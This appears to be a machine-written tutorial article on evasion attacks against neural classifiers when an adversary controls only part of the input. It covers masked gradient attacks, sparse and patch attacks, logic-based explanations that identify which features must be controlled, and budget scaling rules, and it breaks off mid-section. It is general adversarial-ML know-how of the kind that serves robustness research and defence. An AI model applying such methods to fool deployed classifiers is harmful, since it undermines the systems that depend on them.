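# Which parts of a classifier's input an adversary must control

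## What does it mean to attack a classifier through part of its input?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a record of network traffic, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts using labelled examples. A small, carefully computed change to an input can make such a network assign the wrong class. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first pointing out the effect in images. Making an adversarial example for a model already in use is an evasion attack in the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

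In a partial-input attack, the adversary can change only some of the features a classifier reads. A feature is one number or field of the input, such as a pixel value or a packet count, and a region is any set of features treated as a unit. Much of the early research let the adversary alter every part of the input, but many real adversaries cannot do that. For example, someone with a sticker can cover a corner of a road sign but cannot change the sky behind it.

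### Logits, margin and gradient

A neural network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class from the features and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If a road-sign classifier with two classes gives "stop" a logit of 3.1 and "speed limit" a logit of 2.0, softmax gives them probabilities of 75% and 25%.

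The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, so here it is 1.1. If the margin is below zero, the classifier has misclassified the input, so the margin is a convenient quantity for an attack to minimise. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a family of attacks based on random search, minimises it.

A toy version of the road-sign classifier will serve for the rest of the definitions. It reads four features, each between 0 and 1, and its margin for "stop" is

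margin = 4x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ − 3x₄ + 2.45

At the input x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.95) the margin is 1.1. The gradient of a quantity lists its slope for each feature, which is how fast the quantity rises as that feature rises and the others stay fixed. The margin's gradient is (4, 1, −2, −3), so adding 0.01 to the first feature adds 0.04 to the margin. The toy classifier is linear, so these slopes are the same at every input. In a neural network they change from one input to another.

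Attacks usually follow the gradient of the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. A common loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. At this input, the gradient of the cross-entropy is about (−1, −0.25, 0.5, 0.75), which is the margin's gradient multiplied by −1/4. Raising the loss here therefore means lowering the margin.

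### How large a change is

The adversary adds a list of changes, δ, to the input. For example, δ might be (−0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0.05). Four norms are common in the literature, and each reduces δ to a single number in a different way.

| Norm | What it measures | Value for this δ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many features change | 4 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of the sizes of the changes | 0.65 |
| ℓ2 | the square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.35 |
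| ℓ∞ | the largest single change | 0.2 |

The budget limits either the size of the change (epsilon, or ε, under a stated norm) or the number of features changed (k). With an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.2, all features may change at once, each by up to 0.2. With an ℓ0 budget of k = 2, only two features may change, usually by any amount. In images, according to *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), ℓ0 attacks leave a few pixels in glaringly wrong colours, while ℓ∞ attacks make tiny changes but have to alter every pixel.

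Papers state budgets in different units, which makes them harder to compare. A budget of 8/255 refers to images stored on a scale from 0 to 255 and equals about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour pixel holds three numbers, so fifty pixels can mean 150 features. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once however many of its three numbers change, whereas Croce and colleagues treat limits on pixels and limits on single colour values as separate problems whose results are not directly comparable.

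A size budget limits how much an attack can change the input, but not where. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested how much this matters by keeping the ℓ1 budget and also capping the change to any single colour value. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, caps of 32/255 or tighter preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' original success, and the changes spread over nearly three times as many features by the paper's measure. So we can infer very little from an ℓ1 budget alone about which features an attack needs.

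The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its aim. Shirian and colleagues follow the usual practice of computing it only over inputs that the classifier gets right before the attack. Some papers instead report robust error, the share of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right and the attack makes it misclassify 63 of those, the success rate is 70% and the robust error is 73%.

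### What the adversary knows and wants

A white-box adversary knows the whole system, including the model's weights, and can compute gradients. A black-box adversary knows little or nothing about the inside of the model, though it can often submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST calls everything in between gray-box.

An attack is untargeted if the adversary wants the classifier to output any wrong class, and targeted if the adversary wants one particular class, such as "speed limit sign" for a stop sign.

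An adversary may know the values of features it cannot change, as when a white-box adversary sees every feature but can change only three. The gradient attacks below require roughly this kind of knowledge, because the gradient with respect to a feature the adversary controls generally depends on the values of features it does not control.

### The control mask in gradient attacks

The control mask M assigns each feature a 1 if the adversary can change it and a 0 otherwise. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) uses such a mask to confine a computed pattern to the surface of a road sign, and *Evaluation of adversarial attacks sensitivity of classifiers with occluded input data* (Sooksatra and Rivas, 2022) builds one into several standard attacks. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018) uses the opposite convention,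 in which a 1 marks a feature that the adversary cannot change.

The simplest attack to mask is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It looks only at the sign of each slope of the loss and moves every feature by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. With the mask it becomes

x′ = clip(x + ε · sign(M ⊙ gradient))

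where ⊙ means multiplying feature by feature, and clip pulls any value outside the range 0 to 1 back to the nearest end. Where the mask is zero, the product is zero, its sign is zero and the feature stays as it was. (For a targeted attack, the adversary computes the loss for the class it wants and subtracts the step instead of adding it.)

In the toy classifier the signs are (−, −, +, +). When the adversary controls every feature and ε = 0.2, the attack produces (0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 1.0). The fourth feature had only 0.05 of headroom, the distance a feature can move in the useful direction before reaching the end of its valid range, so clipping removed most of its step. The margin still falls from 1.1 to −0.45, and the classifier is wrong. If the adversary controls only the third and fourth features, M = (0, 0, 1, 1), the same step produces (0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0). The margin then falls only to 0.55,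 and the attack fails.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the one-step attack shifts a linear score by ε·m·n, where n is the number of weights and m is their average size, because many small changes add up. With a mask, the sum includes only the features the adversary controls. For example, suppose an image has 784 pixels with weights of average size 0.1, and the budget is ε = 0.1 per pixel. Full control shifts the score by 7.84, while control of 100 pixels with the same average weight shifts it by 1. Ignoring clipping, the adversary with 100 pixels can make up the difference with nearly eight times the budget per pixel, or by controlling pixels whose weights are nearly eight times the average size.

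For logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, one step is also the best possible attack under an ℓ∞ budget. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s with a budget of ε = 0.25, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Neural networks are nonlinear, so one long step can overshoot. Sooksatra and Rivas attacked a small photograph of a car through its top half only. Their one-step attack succeeded at ε = 0.02, but at ε = 0.14 the classifier labeled the image "automobile" again.

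Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many small steps and computing the gradient afresh at each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give, with the mask added, each step is

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(M ⊙ gradient at x(t)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the result to the allowed set. For an ℓ∞ budget, Π moves any feature more than ε from its original value back to that limit, then clips the result to the range 0 to 1. The attack often starts from a random point inside the budget. A masked version must apply the mask to that random start too, or it will change features the adversary does not control.

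*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes projected gradient descent as the standard benchmark attack. Mądry and colleagues provided part of the case for it when they restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. But their attack could change every pixel, so the results are at best indirect evidence of how well gradient steps find attacks confined to a small region of an image.

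### Three kinds of partial control

The mask can come about in three ways.

When the adversary controls **a fixed region**, circumstances determine the mask, and the adversary chooses only the values inside it. This happens with malware, where Sooksatra and Rivas note that an attacker can change only the parts of a program that can be altered without breaking it. An adversary who has taken over one of several sensors, or who supplies one party's share of the data, is in the same position.

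In a **sparse attack**, the adversary also chooses the mask, which can have at most k ones, so it can change any k features. Text is a natural setting because a writer can swap a few words anywhere in a message but cannot swap many without changing its meaning.

In a patch attack, the adversary chooses one small contiguous area of the input and may change everything inside it. A familiar real-world example is a sticker on a stop sign, where the choice of place is limited because the sticker has to go on the sign.

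The three kinds of attack differ in how many masks are possible. Croce and colleagues test all three on photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all. A border two pixels wide is a fixed region of 1,776 pixels, so there is only one mask. A patch of 20 × 20 pixels has 42,025 possible positions, few enough for an adversary to try every one. If the adversary can choose any 50 pixels, there are roughly 10¹⁷⁰ masks, too many to try them all.

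With the same number of features and the same budget per feature, an adversary who can choose any features does at least as well as one who can only choose where to place a fixed shape. Choosing the placement, in turn, works at least as well as being confined to one fixed area of that shape. The toy classifier's six possible pairs of features are enough to show this full ordering.

| Features controlled | Adjacent? | Margin after attack, ε = 0.2 | Smallest ε that brings the margin to zero |
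|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | yes | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1 and 3 | no | −0.10 | 0.18 |
| 1 and 4 | no | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 2 and 3 | yes | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 2 and 4 | no | 0.75 | none |
| 3 and 4 | yes | 0.55 | 0.48 |

At ε = 0.2, an adversary who can change only features 3 and 4 fails. An adversary who can place a two-feature patch anywhere chooses features 1 and 2 and narrowly fails, while one who can choose any two features picks 1 and 3 and succeeds. However, sparse and patch attacks usually don't limit the size of the change, and without that limit any adjacent pair is enough, even 3 and 4. Comparing results for different kinds of control is therefore of little use unless the budgets match.

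### Two questions about a region

The table separates two easily confused questions. The first is how vulnerable a given region is. Each row gives the answer for one pair, either as the margin left after an attack of fixed size or as the smallest budget that works. The second is which region of a given size is most vulnerable, which requires comparing all the rows.

A defender worried about one exposed sensor needs to know how often attacks through that sensor succeed, while an adversary deciding where to put a sticker needs to know which region is best to attack. Neither answer gives the other. A high success rate through one region does not show that the region is special, since other regions of the same size might work just as well, and little can be inferred about a typical region from the best one in an image.

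*Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2019) studies networks that label every pixel of a scene, and it separates attacking through a given mask from choosing the mask. It first attacks through a predefined mask, then divides the mask into patches and searches for an attack that changes as few of them as possible. *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor* (2025) focuses on choosing the mask. It ranks features by gradient size, applies a one-step attack to only the top fraction, and varies that fraction from none of the input to all of it.

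Both answers depend on the input. Sooksatra and Rivas found that an image of a handwritten 4 was easier to attack through its top half, where a small change closes the gap and makes a 9. For the photograph of the car, two of their four attacks needed a smaller change in the bottom half than in the top, and the other two needed a change of the same size in either half.

The answers also depend on the budget. At ε = 0.2, the best pair in the toy classifier is features 1 and 3. At ε = 0.05, it is features 1 and 4, because feature 4 has a steeper slope than feature 3 and enough headroom for a step that small. Neither pair flips the class at the smaller budget, but 1 and 4 gets closer. In a linear model, one can calculate what each feature contributes at a given ε and choose the features that contribute most. Ranking features one at a time can miss the best set in a neural network, because the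 slopes shift as the features move, so each feature's contribution depends on how the others change.

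## Which sets of features are enough to change a prediction?

With four features, a person can work out by hand which sets let an attack succeed, but with hundreds there are far too many sets to try. Logic-based explanation, a field that uses automated reasoning to explain single predictions, offers an exact method for finding these sets. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) describes the field's two main types of explanation. An abductive explanation answers "why this class?", and a contrastive explanation answers "why not some other class?". Researchers designed both to help people understand decisions, but these explanations also identify which features an adversary needs and which a defender has to protect.

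### Contrastive and abductive explanations

Write κ for the classifier, v for the input and c for the class that κ predicts at v. A set of features Y is enough to change the prediction if

some input x agrees with v on every feature outside Y and has κ(x) ≠ c.

A contrastive explanation (CXp) is a minimal set of features that an adversary could control to change the prediction. Changing the features in the set can change the prediction, but changing only some of them cannot.

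A set of features X is enough to secure the prediction if

every input x that agrees with v on all the features in X has κ(x) = c.

An abductive explanation (AXp) is a minimal set of features for a defender to protect. If the adversary cannot change any feature in the set, the prediction stays the same whatever happens to the other features. Protecting only some of the features in the set is not enough to guarantee this.

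For example, suppose a classifier computes f = x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃), where each feature is 0 or 1. On the input (1, 1, 1), it predicts 1. Setting x₁ to 0 changes the prediction, so {1} is a contrastive explanation (CXp). Setting only x₂ or only x₃ to 0 does not change it, but setting both to 0 does, so {2, 3} is also a CXp. The set {1, 2} is enough to change the prediction too, but it is not a CXp because the adversary does not need feature 2.

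Protecting feature 1 alone is not enough to defend the same prediction, because the adversary could still set features 2 and 3 to 0. Protecting either features 1 and 2 or features 1 and 3 is enough, so the AXps are {1, 2} and {1, 3}.

A CXp is minimal in that every feature in it is needed, but it need not be the smallest CXp. Here {2, 3} is a CXp, and so is the smaller set {1}. The same is true of AXps. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) gives an example of a three-feature network in which both {1, 2} and {3} are AXps.

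When the size of the changes is unlimited, the smallest number of features a sparse attack must change equals the size of the smallest contrastive explanation (CXp). *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes this link between CXps and the ℓ0 norm. An adversarial example that changes k features shows that those features are enough to change the prediction, but changing a different set of k features may not be.

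A CXp has three limits as a description of a real attack. First, it shows that a successful change exists, but an adversary who knows little about the model might not find it. Second, it covers only untargeted attacks. For an attack that targets class t, the condition κ(x) ≠ c would become κ(x) = t. Third, the basic definition treats every combination of feature values as possible. Some combinations of fields may never occur in a network record, and a CXp that relies on one of them is no use to an adversary. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) describes how to add a constraint that rules out such inputs.

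### How CXps determine AXps

A hitting set of a collection of feature sets is a set that shares at least one feature with every set in the collection. The AXps are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the CXps, and vice versa. In the example, a set that shares a feature with both {1} and {2, 3} must contain feature 1 and either 2 or 3, so the two AXps are {1, 2} and {1, 3}.

The proof is short. Suppose the defender protects a set X and the adversary controls everything else.

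1. If X misses some CXp entirely, the adversary controls all of that CXp and can change the prediction, so X is not enough to secure it.
2. If X is not enough to secure the prediction, the adversary's features are enough to change it. Remove features from the adversary's set, one at a time, for as long as the remaining ones are still enough. What is left is a CXp, and X misses it.
3. So X is enough to secure the prediction exactly when it shares a feature with every CXp. The minimal sets of this kind are the AXps.

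Exchanging the two roles proves the other half. If the adversary's set contains no feature from some AXp, the defender controls every feature in that AXp, so the prediction cannot change. Conversely, if the adversary's set is not enough to change the prediction, the features outside it guarantee the prediction, so they include an entire AXp.

*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves the same result for attacks of limited size. The original version comes from Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing system faults.

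### When must the adversary control a feature?

A feature is indispensable to the adversary if no attack can succeed without it, which means that it lies in every CXp. One does not need a list of CXps to find out. A set containing just feature i hits every CXp exactly when i lies in every CXp, so by the duality, feature i is indispensable exactly when fixing it alone secures the prediction. (If nothing can change the prediction, there are no CXps and the test has no meaning.)

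In the example, there is no single feature that the adversary must control. If the defender fixes feature 1, the adversary can set features 2 and 3 to 0, and if the defender fixes feature 2 or 3, the adversary can set feature 1 to 0. Feature 1 is the most powerful of the three because it can change the prediction alone, but the adversary can succeed without it.

Bassan and Katz prove that a feature that can change the prediction on its own is in every AXp, so the defender of this prediction has to protect feature 1. Showing that an attack can work through a feature does not show that protecting the feature would stop every attack. For that, every attack must need the feature.

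It is often easy to show that no single feature is needed to change a prediction. Two successful attacks on the same input that change entirely different features are enough, because at least one of them leaves any given feature unchanged.

The test also works for regions. If fixing a region guarantees the prediction, every successful attack must change at least one feature in it. In the example, {1, 2} is such a region, although neither feature is indispensable on its own. An AXp is therefore a minimal region in which the adversary must control at least one feature.

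### What happens when the size of the change is limited

So far, the adversary could change a feature by any amount. Huang and Marques-Silva limit the change by adding the condition ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε to both definitions, under whichever norm the attack uses. The results are called distance-restricted explanations. The duality and the test for an indispensable feature still hold, but the sets can change with ε.

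The toy road-sign classifier from the previous section has a margin of 1.1. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, an adversary can lower the margin by 0.8, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.15 by changing features 1 to 4 respectively. A set of features is enough to change the prediction if its reductions add up to more than 1.1. The table below gives the results for other budgets.

| ε (ℓ∞) | CXps | AXps | Indispensable to the adversary |
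|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | the empty set | no attack exists |
| 0.2 | {1, 3}, {1, 2, 4} | {1}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} | feature 1 |
| 0.3 | {1} | {1} | feature 1 |
| 0.5 | {1}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} | {1, 3}, {1, 2, 4} | none |

At ε = 0.2, the adversary needs feature 1 to change the prediction, but feature 1 alone is not enough. At 0.3, feature 1 is still necessary and is enough on its own. Above about 0.32, the other three features together can change the prediction, so the adversary no longer needs feature 1.

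A set that is enough at one budget is still enough at any larger budget under the same norm, but Huang and Marques-Silva point out that it may stop being minimal. Features 1 and 3 form a CXp at a budget of 0.2 but not at 0.3, because feature 1 alone is then enough.

The norm also matters. With an ℓ1 budget of 0.5, the absolute changes to all features can total at most 0.5, so features 2, 3 and 4 together can lower the margin by at most 1.05, too little to change the prediction. The only CXp is then {1}, which makes feature 1 indispensable, whereas it is not indispensable with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. A statement that an adversary "must" control some feature is therefore incomplete without the norm and the budget.

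An AXp also secures the prediction at only one input. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that any classifier of real-valued features that predicts more than one class has inputs at which an arbitrarily small change alters the prediction, because the prediction must switch somewhere between two inputs of different classes. They conclude that efforts to certify robustness are futile. This is a good objection to claims about all possible inputs, but it does not affect an AXp's claim about one input.

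### Finding a set with a verifier

A robustness verifier is a program that takes an input, a list of features that may change and a budget, and either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) describes the usual method, branch and bound. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over all allowed changes. If the bound is above zero, no attack can succeed. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem in two and tries again on each half, while also looking for an adversarial example.

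Many networks consist largely of ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The verifier can split a problem into two, one for each case of a ReLU, which tightens the bounds. In the worst case, the number of subproblems grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

The deletion algorithm finds a CXp by calling the verifier once for each feature. After checking that an attack exists, it starts with every feature free to change. It then fixes each feature in turn at its original value and calls the verifier. The feature stays fixed if an attack still exists and becomes free again otherwise. With f at (1, 1, 1), the steps are as follows.

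| Feature to fix | Features free in this call | Can the prediction change? | What happens to the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | yes | stays fixed |
| 2 | 3 | no | becomes free again |
| 3 | 2 | no | becomes free again |

The free features at the end are {2, 3}, which is a CXp. It is minimal because the algorithm frees a feature again only when the attack fails without it. Each later step leaves the set of free features the same or smaller, so the attack would still fail without that feature at the end.

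The order in which the features are processed determines which CXp is found. Going through them in the order 3, 2, 1 produces {1} instead. A single run therefore gives a minimal set, but not necessarily the smallest one.

To find an AXp, the algorithm starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. If the verifier then finds an attack, the algorithm fixes that feature again. In the example, trying the features in the order 1, 2, 3 gives the AXp {1, 3}.

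Verifiers often run out of time. When that happens in the search for an AXp, Huang and Marques-Silva keep the feature being tested fixed, as though the verifier had found an attack. Protecting the final set still guarantees the prediction, but the set may include features that don't need protection. In the search for a CXp, the safe choice is to leave the feature free. The resulting set is still enough to change the prediction, but it may be larger than necessary.

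Testing whether a feature is indispensable takes only one verifier call, but that call is hard because every other feature is free to vary. Testing whether a feature by itself can change the prediction is much easier because all the other features are fixed. Bassan and Katz found that verifiers usually complete such calls quickly.

Binary search can reduce the number of calls when the CXp is small. The algorithm orders the features and finds the shortest initial run that is enough to change the prediction. The last feature in that run belongs to the CXp, and every feature after it can stay fixed. Repeating this on the shorter list finds the remaining features. The number of calls grows with the size of the CXp times the logarithm of the number of features, so the method loses its advantage when the CXp is large.

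### How large a network can these methods handle?

Huang and Marques-Silva report that, before 2023, exact methods without a size limit could handle only about 20 ReLUs. They used distance-restricted explanations and a verifier called Marabou to compute AXps for 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLUs. Each AXp took only five calls to the verifier because the networks read five features, but Huang and Marques-Silva allowed up to 80 minutes per call. Calls took longer with a budget of 0.1 than with 0.05 because the verifier had more possible changes to rule out.

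Images have many more features. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) looked for CXps in networks that classify handwritten digits or road signs, running up to 30 verifier calls at once. Their parallel algorithm found a CXp in every test.

| Network | ε (ℓ∞) | Average number of features in the CXp | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs, fully connected | 0.15 | 216 | 68 seconds |
| Road signs, small convolutional | 0.008 | 130 | 18 seconds |
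| Digits, small fully connected | 0.08 | 66 | 91 seconds |
| Digits, fully connected | 0.08 | 186 | 588 seconds |
| Digits, convolutional | 0.15 | 572 | 933 seconds |

For three of the five networks, ordinary binary search, making one call at a time, did not finish any test within four hours. On the larger fully connected digit network, it averaged 1,235 calls, more than the 784 that one call per pixel would have taken.

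The CXps are large, covering 73% of the image on average for the convolutional digit network. Each CXp is minimal, so an adversary who lost control of any one of its pixels could not change the prediction through the others at that budget. But it is not necessarily the smallest set that works, so a different set with far fewer pixels might also be enough.

Listing many CXps for the same image shows how much they overlap. Izza and Marques-Silva listed up to 100 per image and calculated the share that contained each pixel. An indispensable pixel would appear in every CXp, but appearing in every CXp on an incomplete list doesn't prove that a pixel is indispensable. The CXps listed for one road sign averaged 59 pixels each and together used only 160, so they overlapped heavily. Listing took an average of about four minutes for road signs and two hours for digits.

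De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban used a much larger digit network, with about 230,000 ReLUs. At that size, the verifier runs out of time so often that the usual algorithm produces an AXp-like set covering much of the image. Their algorithm, FaVeX, labels a feature invariant if the verifier proves that it can vary safely, counterfactual if the verifier finds an attack when that feature becomes free, and unknown if the verifier runs out of time.

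FaVeX also leaves the unknown features free in later calls, which makes attacks easier to find. In a small tumour classifier with nine features, the usual algorithm kept features 6, 7 and 9, but it found an attack only for feature 6 and timed out on the other two. FaVeX kept features 6, 7, 8 and 9 and found attacks for all of them except 7. Its set is larger, but it is clear which features in the set have a known attack. On the digit network, the counterfactual pixels covered only a small part of the image and corresponded to a recognisable change from one digit to another.

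### Why exact answers are hard, and what approximations give up

Marques-Silva reports that finding one explanation takes polynomial time for some classifiers, including decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers. Finding one is harder for neural networks. Verifying a single property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The deletion algorithm needs one such verification per feature.

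Listing every CXp is harder still because there can be so many. Consider a classifier that takes a majority vote of 101 features, all equal to 1. Changing the result takes at least 51 of them, and any 51 are enough, so there are about 2 × 10²⁹ CXps.

An algorithm can sometimes find a smallest CXp without listing them all. Izza and Marques-Silva's 2024 paper describes a method that repeatedly guesses a smallest set that hits (shares a feature with) every AXp found so far. If the guess is enough to change the prediction, it is a smallest CXp. Otherwise, the features outside it contain a new AXp, which the method adds to its list before guessing again. In the example f, once the method has found the AXps {1, 2} and {1, 3}, it guesses {1}, which is enough to change the prediction. However, finding a smallest hitting set is NP-complete, and the paper's experiments do not test this method.

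Bassan and Katz instead estimate how far a given AXp is from the smallest one. Every feature that can change the prediction alone must be in the smallest AXp, and so must at least one member of every pair that can change it together. Counting these gives a lower limit on its size, while the deletion algorithm gives an upper limit. They tested this on the 100 digit images about which a network with two hidden layers, of 30 and 10 units, was least confident. After an hour, the upper limit was on average 1.61 times the lower one, so a defender who used these AXps would protect at most about 60% more pixels than necessary, on average. For a similar network that classifies clothing, the upper limit was on average 1.19 times the lower one.

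*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exact verifier with bounds that take less computation. The bounds give each feature a worst-case contribution to changing the prediction, and the method frees as many features as it can while the total stays within the margin. It has to add up the contributions because two features that are each harmless alone may not be harmless together, as with features 2 and 3 in f. The contributions are exact in the toy road-sign classifier but overestimated in a neural network, so the features left fixed are certain to secure the prediction, though some may be unnecessary. Boumazouza and colleagues report producing the first such explanations for a ResNet, a common type of deep image network, on small colour photographs.

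None of these approximations can be used to show that a feature is indispensable just because it remains in the final set. It may be there because the verifier ran out of time or the bounds were loose. (Heuristic sparse attacks have the opposite weakness, since they can show that a set of pixels works but not that a smaller set would fail.)

Grouping pixels into regions also makes the problem smaller. When Bassan and Katz divided each image into regions of related pixels and treated each region as one feature, every run finished within the hour, whereas some runs on single pixels had not. The resulting AXp is less precise, because it includes a whole region even if only one pixel in it matters. The defender therefore protects more of the image than necessary.

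*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses concepts such as "harbour" or "forest" instead of pixels, which makes it possible to explain the predictions of larger models, including ResNet18 and VGG19. But the method removes a concept by editing the numbers inside the network, which an adversary with a sticker cannot do. A defender therefore cannot tell from a minimal set of concepts which pixels to protect.

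## How much of the input must the adversary control?

A verifier can compute exactly how much of the input an adversary must control, but only for one input at a time and for fairly small networks. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the budget an adversary needs when it controls only a given region. The formula leads to a rule for how that budget grows as the region shrinks, and researchers have tested the rule on much larger networks.

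### The smallest change through a region

A linear classifier with two classes, like the toy road-sign classifier, computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, w·x + b, and the sign of this score decides the class. Suppose the adversary controls only the features in a region S, and write w_S for the weights of those features. Measured in the ℓp norm, the smallest change that brings the score to zero has size

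|w·x + b| / ‖w_S‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The denominator is the size of the region's weights, measured in the ℓq norm, which is the dual of the norm used to measure the change. For an ℓ∞ budget, q is 1 and the denominator is the sum of the weights' absolute values. For an ℓ2 budget, q is also 2. For an ℓ1 budget, q is infinite and the denominator is the largest absolute value among the weights.

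A change δ inside the region moves the score by w_S·δ, which is at most ‖w_S‖_q ‖δ‖_p by Hölder's inequality. The adversary has to move the score by |w·x + b|, so ‖δ‖_p must be at least |w·x + b| / ‖w_S‖_q.

The adversary can achieve this minimum if the features have enough room to change. Under ℓ∞, the adversary takes one masked step of the fast gradient sign method. Under ℓ2, it moves each feature in proportion to its weight, and under ℓ1 it applies the whole perturbation to the feature with the largest weight. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) proves the same formula differently.

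The formula gives too low a figure when the features don't have enough headroom. For features 3 and 4 of the toy road-sign classifier under ℓ∞, it gives 1.1/5 = 0.22, but the true figure is 0.48 because feature 4 can move by only 0.05.

With more than two classes, the adversary can aim for any wrong class. The formula then applies to each wrong class separately, with w as the difference between that class's weights and the predicted class's weights. The adversary picks the class with the smallest result. The easiest class to reach can differ from one region to another.

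### The best region depends on the norm

For a classifier with weights w = (4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1) and an input whose score is 2, the table gives the smallest budget that brings the score to zero.

| Features controlled | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 to 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 1 |
| all six | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.5 |

Under ℓ∞, controlling feature 1 is exactly as effective as controlling the last four features together. Under ℓ2, an adversary who controls the last four needs twice the budget to have the same effect as one who controls feature 1. Controlling feature 2 as well as the last four is more effective than controlling feature 1 under ℓ∞, but still less effective under ℓ2.

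An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each feature separately, so the adversary can change every extra feature it controls by the full amount. An ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget is shared among the features, which favours regions with a few large weights. A defender who ranks regions under one norm may therefore protect the wrong region against an adversary limited by a different norm.

### A rule for random regions

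A defender often knows roughly how many features an adversary could control but not which ones, or has not yet trained the model. Godfrey and colleagues asked what to expect when the adversary controls d features picked at random from n.

Their argument starts from the average of |w_i|^q. Over many random regions, its average inside the region equals its average over the whole input. So ‖w_S‖_q raised to the power q is, on average, d/n of what it is for the whole input. Taking the q-th root gives

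‖w_S‖_q ≈ (d/n)^(1/q) · ‖w‖_q

By the formula, an adversary who controls a random region of size d in an input of size n needs (n/d)^(1/q) times the budget of one who controls the whole input. Success should then depend on the budget ε and the region size d only through ε·(d/n)^(1/q).

Godfrey and colleagues give the example of an adversary who can change 50 of a model's 500 features. By this rule, the adversary needs a budget √10 (about 3.2) times as large under ℓ2, and 10 times as large under ℓ∞, as an adversary who controls all 500. With 5 features, the multiples are 10 and 100.

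Under ℓ∞, the rule soon requires impossible changes. If an attack on the whole image needs ε = 8/255, the rule implies that an adversary who controls 3% of the features needs about 255/255, the full range from black to white. Most pixels start between those extremes and can't change that much, so for a model this robust the rule must already fail when the adversary controls somewhat more than 3% of the features.

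### A gap in the derivation

The step that takes the q-th root replaces the average of the roots with the root of the average. Under ℓ∞ this causes no error, because q is 1 and there is no root to take. Under ℓ2 it overstates the average size of a region's weights. In the six-feature example, the rule gives 2 for one random feature, while the actual average is 1.67. The gap narrows as regions grow. For three random features, the rule gives 3.46 and the actual average is 3.27.

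A second problem, under every norm, is that an attack's success depends on which region the adversary controls, and the average region may be unlike most regions. Under ℓ∞, the rule gives a budget of 1.2 for one random feature, six times the 0.2 needed with full control. That budget is enough for an attack through feature 1 or feature 2, but the other four features each need a budget of 2, so the attack fails for two thirds of the possible regions.

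In the extreme case, all the weight is on a single feature. A random region with 1% of the features then excludes that feature 99% of the time, and whenever it is excluded, no budget is large enough. Yet the rule predicts that ten times the ℓ2 budget is enough.

The rule therefore holds only if the weights are spread widely enough that nearly every random region of a given size gets a share of the weight roughly proportional to its size. This is plausible for the thousands of pixel values in a photograph, but much less so for a handful of fields in a network record.

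### How well neural networks follow the rule

Godfrey and colleagues tested the rule on three image classifiers: a small convolutional network for MNIST (handwritten digits), a ResNet9 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and a ResNet50 for ImageNet (larger photographs with 150,528 features each). They attacked every validation image for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a random 10,000 for ImageNet.

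The attack ran 16 steps of projected gradient descent on a random set of features, drawn anew for each image, and left the other features unchanged. The experiments covered a grid of budgets and region sizes, with 32 of each for the two smaller networks and 8 of each for ImageNet. Some standard step sizes were too short for the attack to use its whole budget, which would have distorted the comparison, so the experiments used longer ones.

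What they call success is robust error. The ResNet50 already misclassifies about 27% of images without any attack, so its results start from there.

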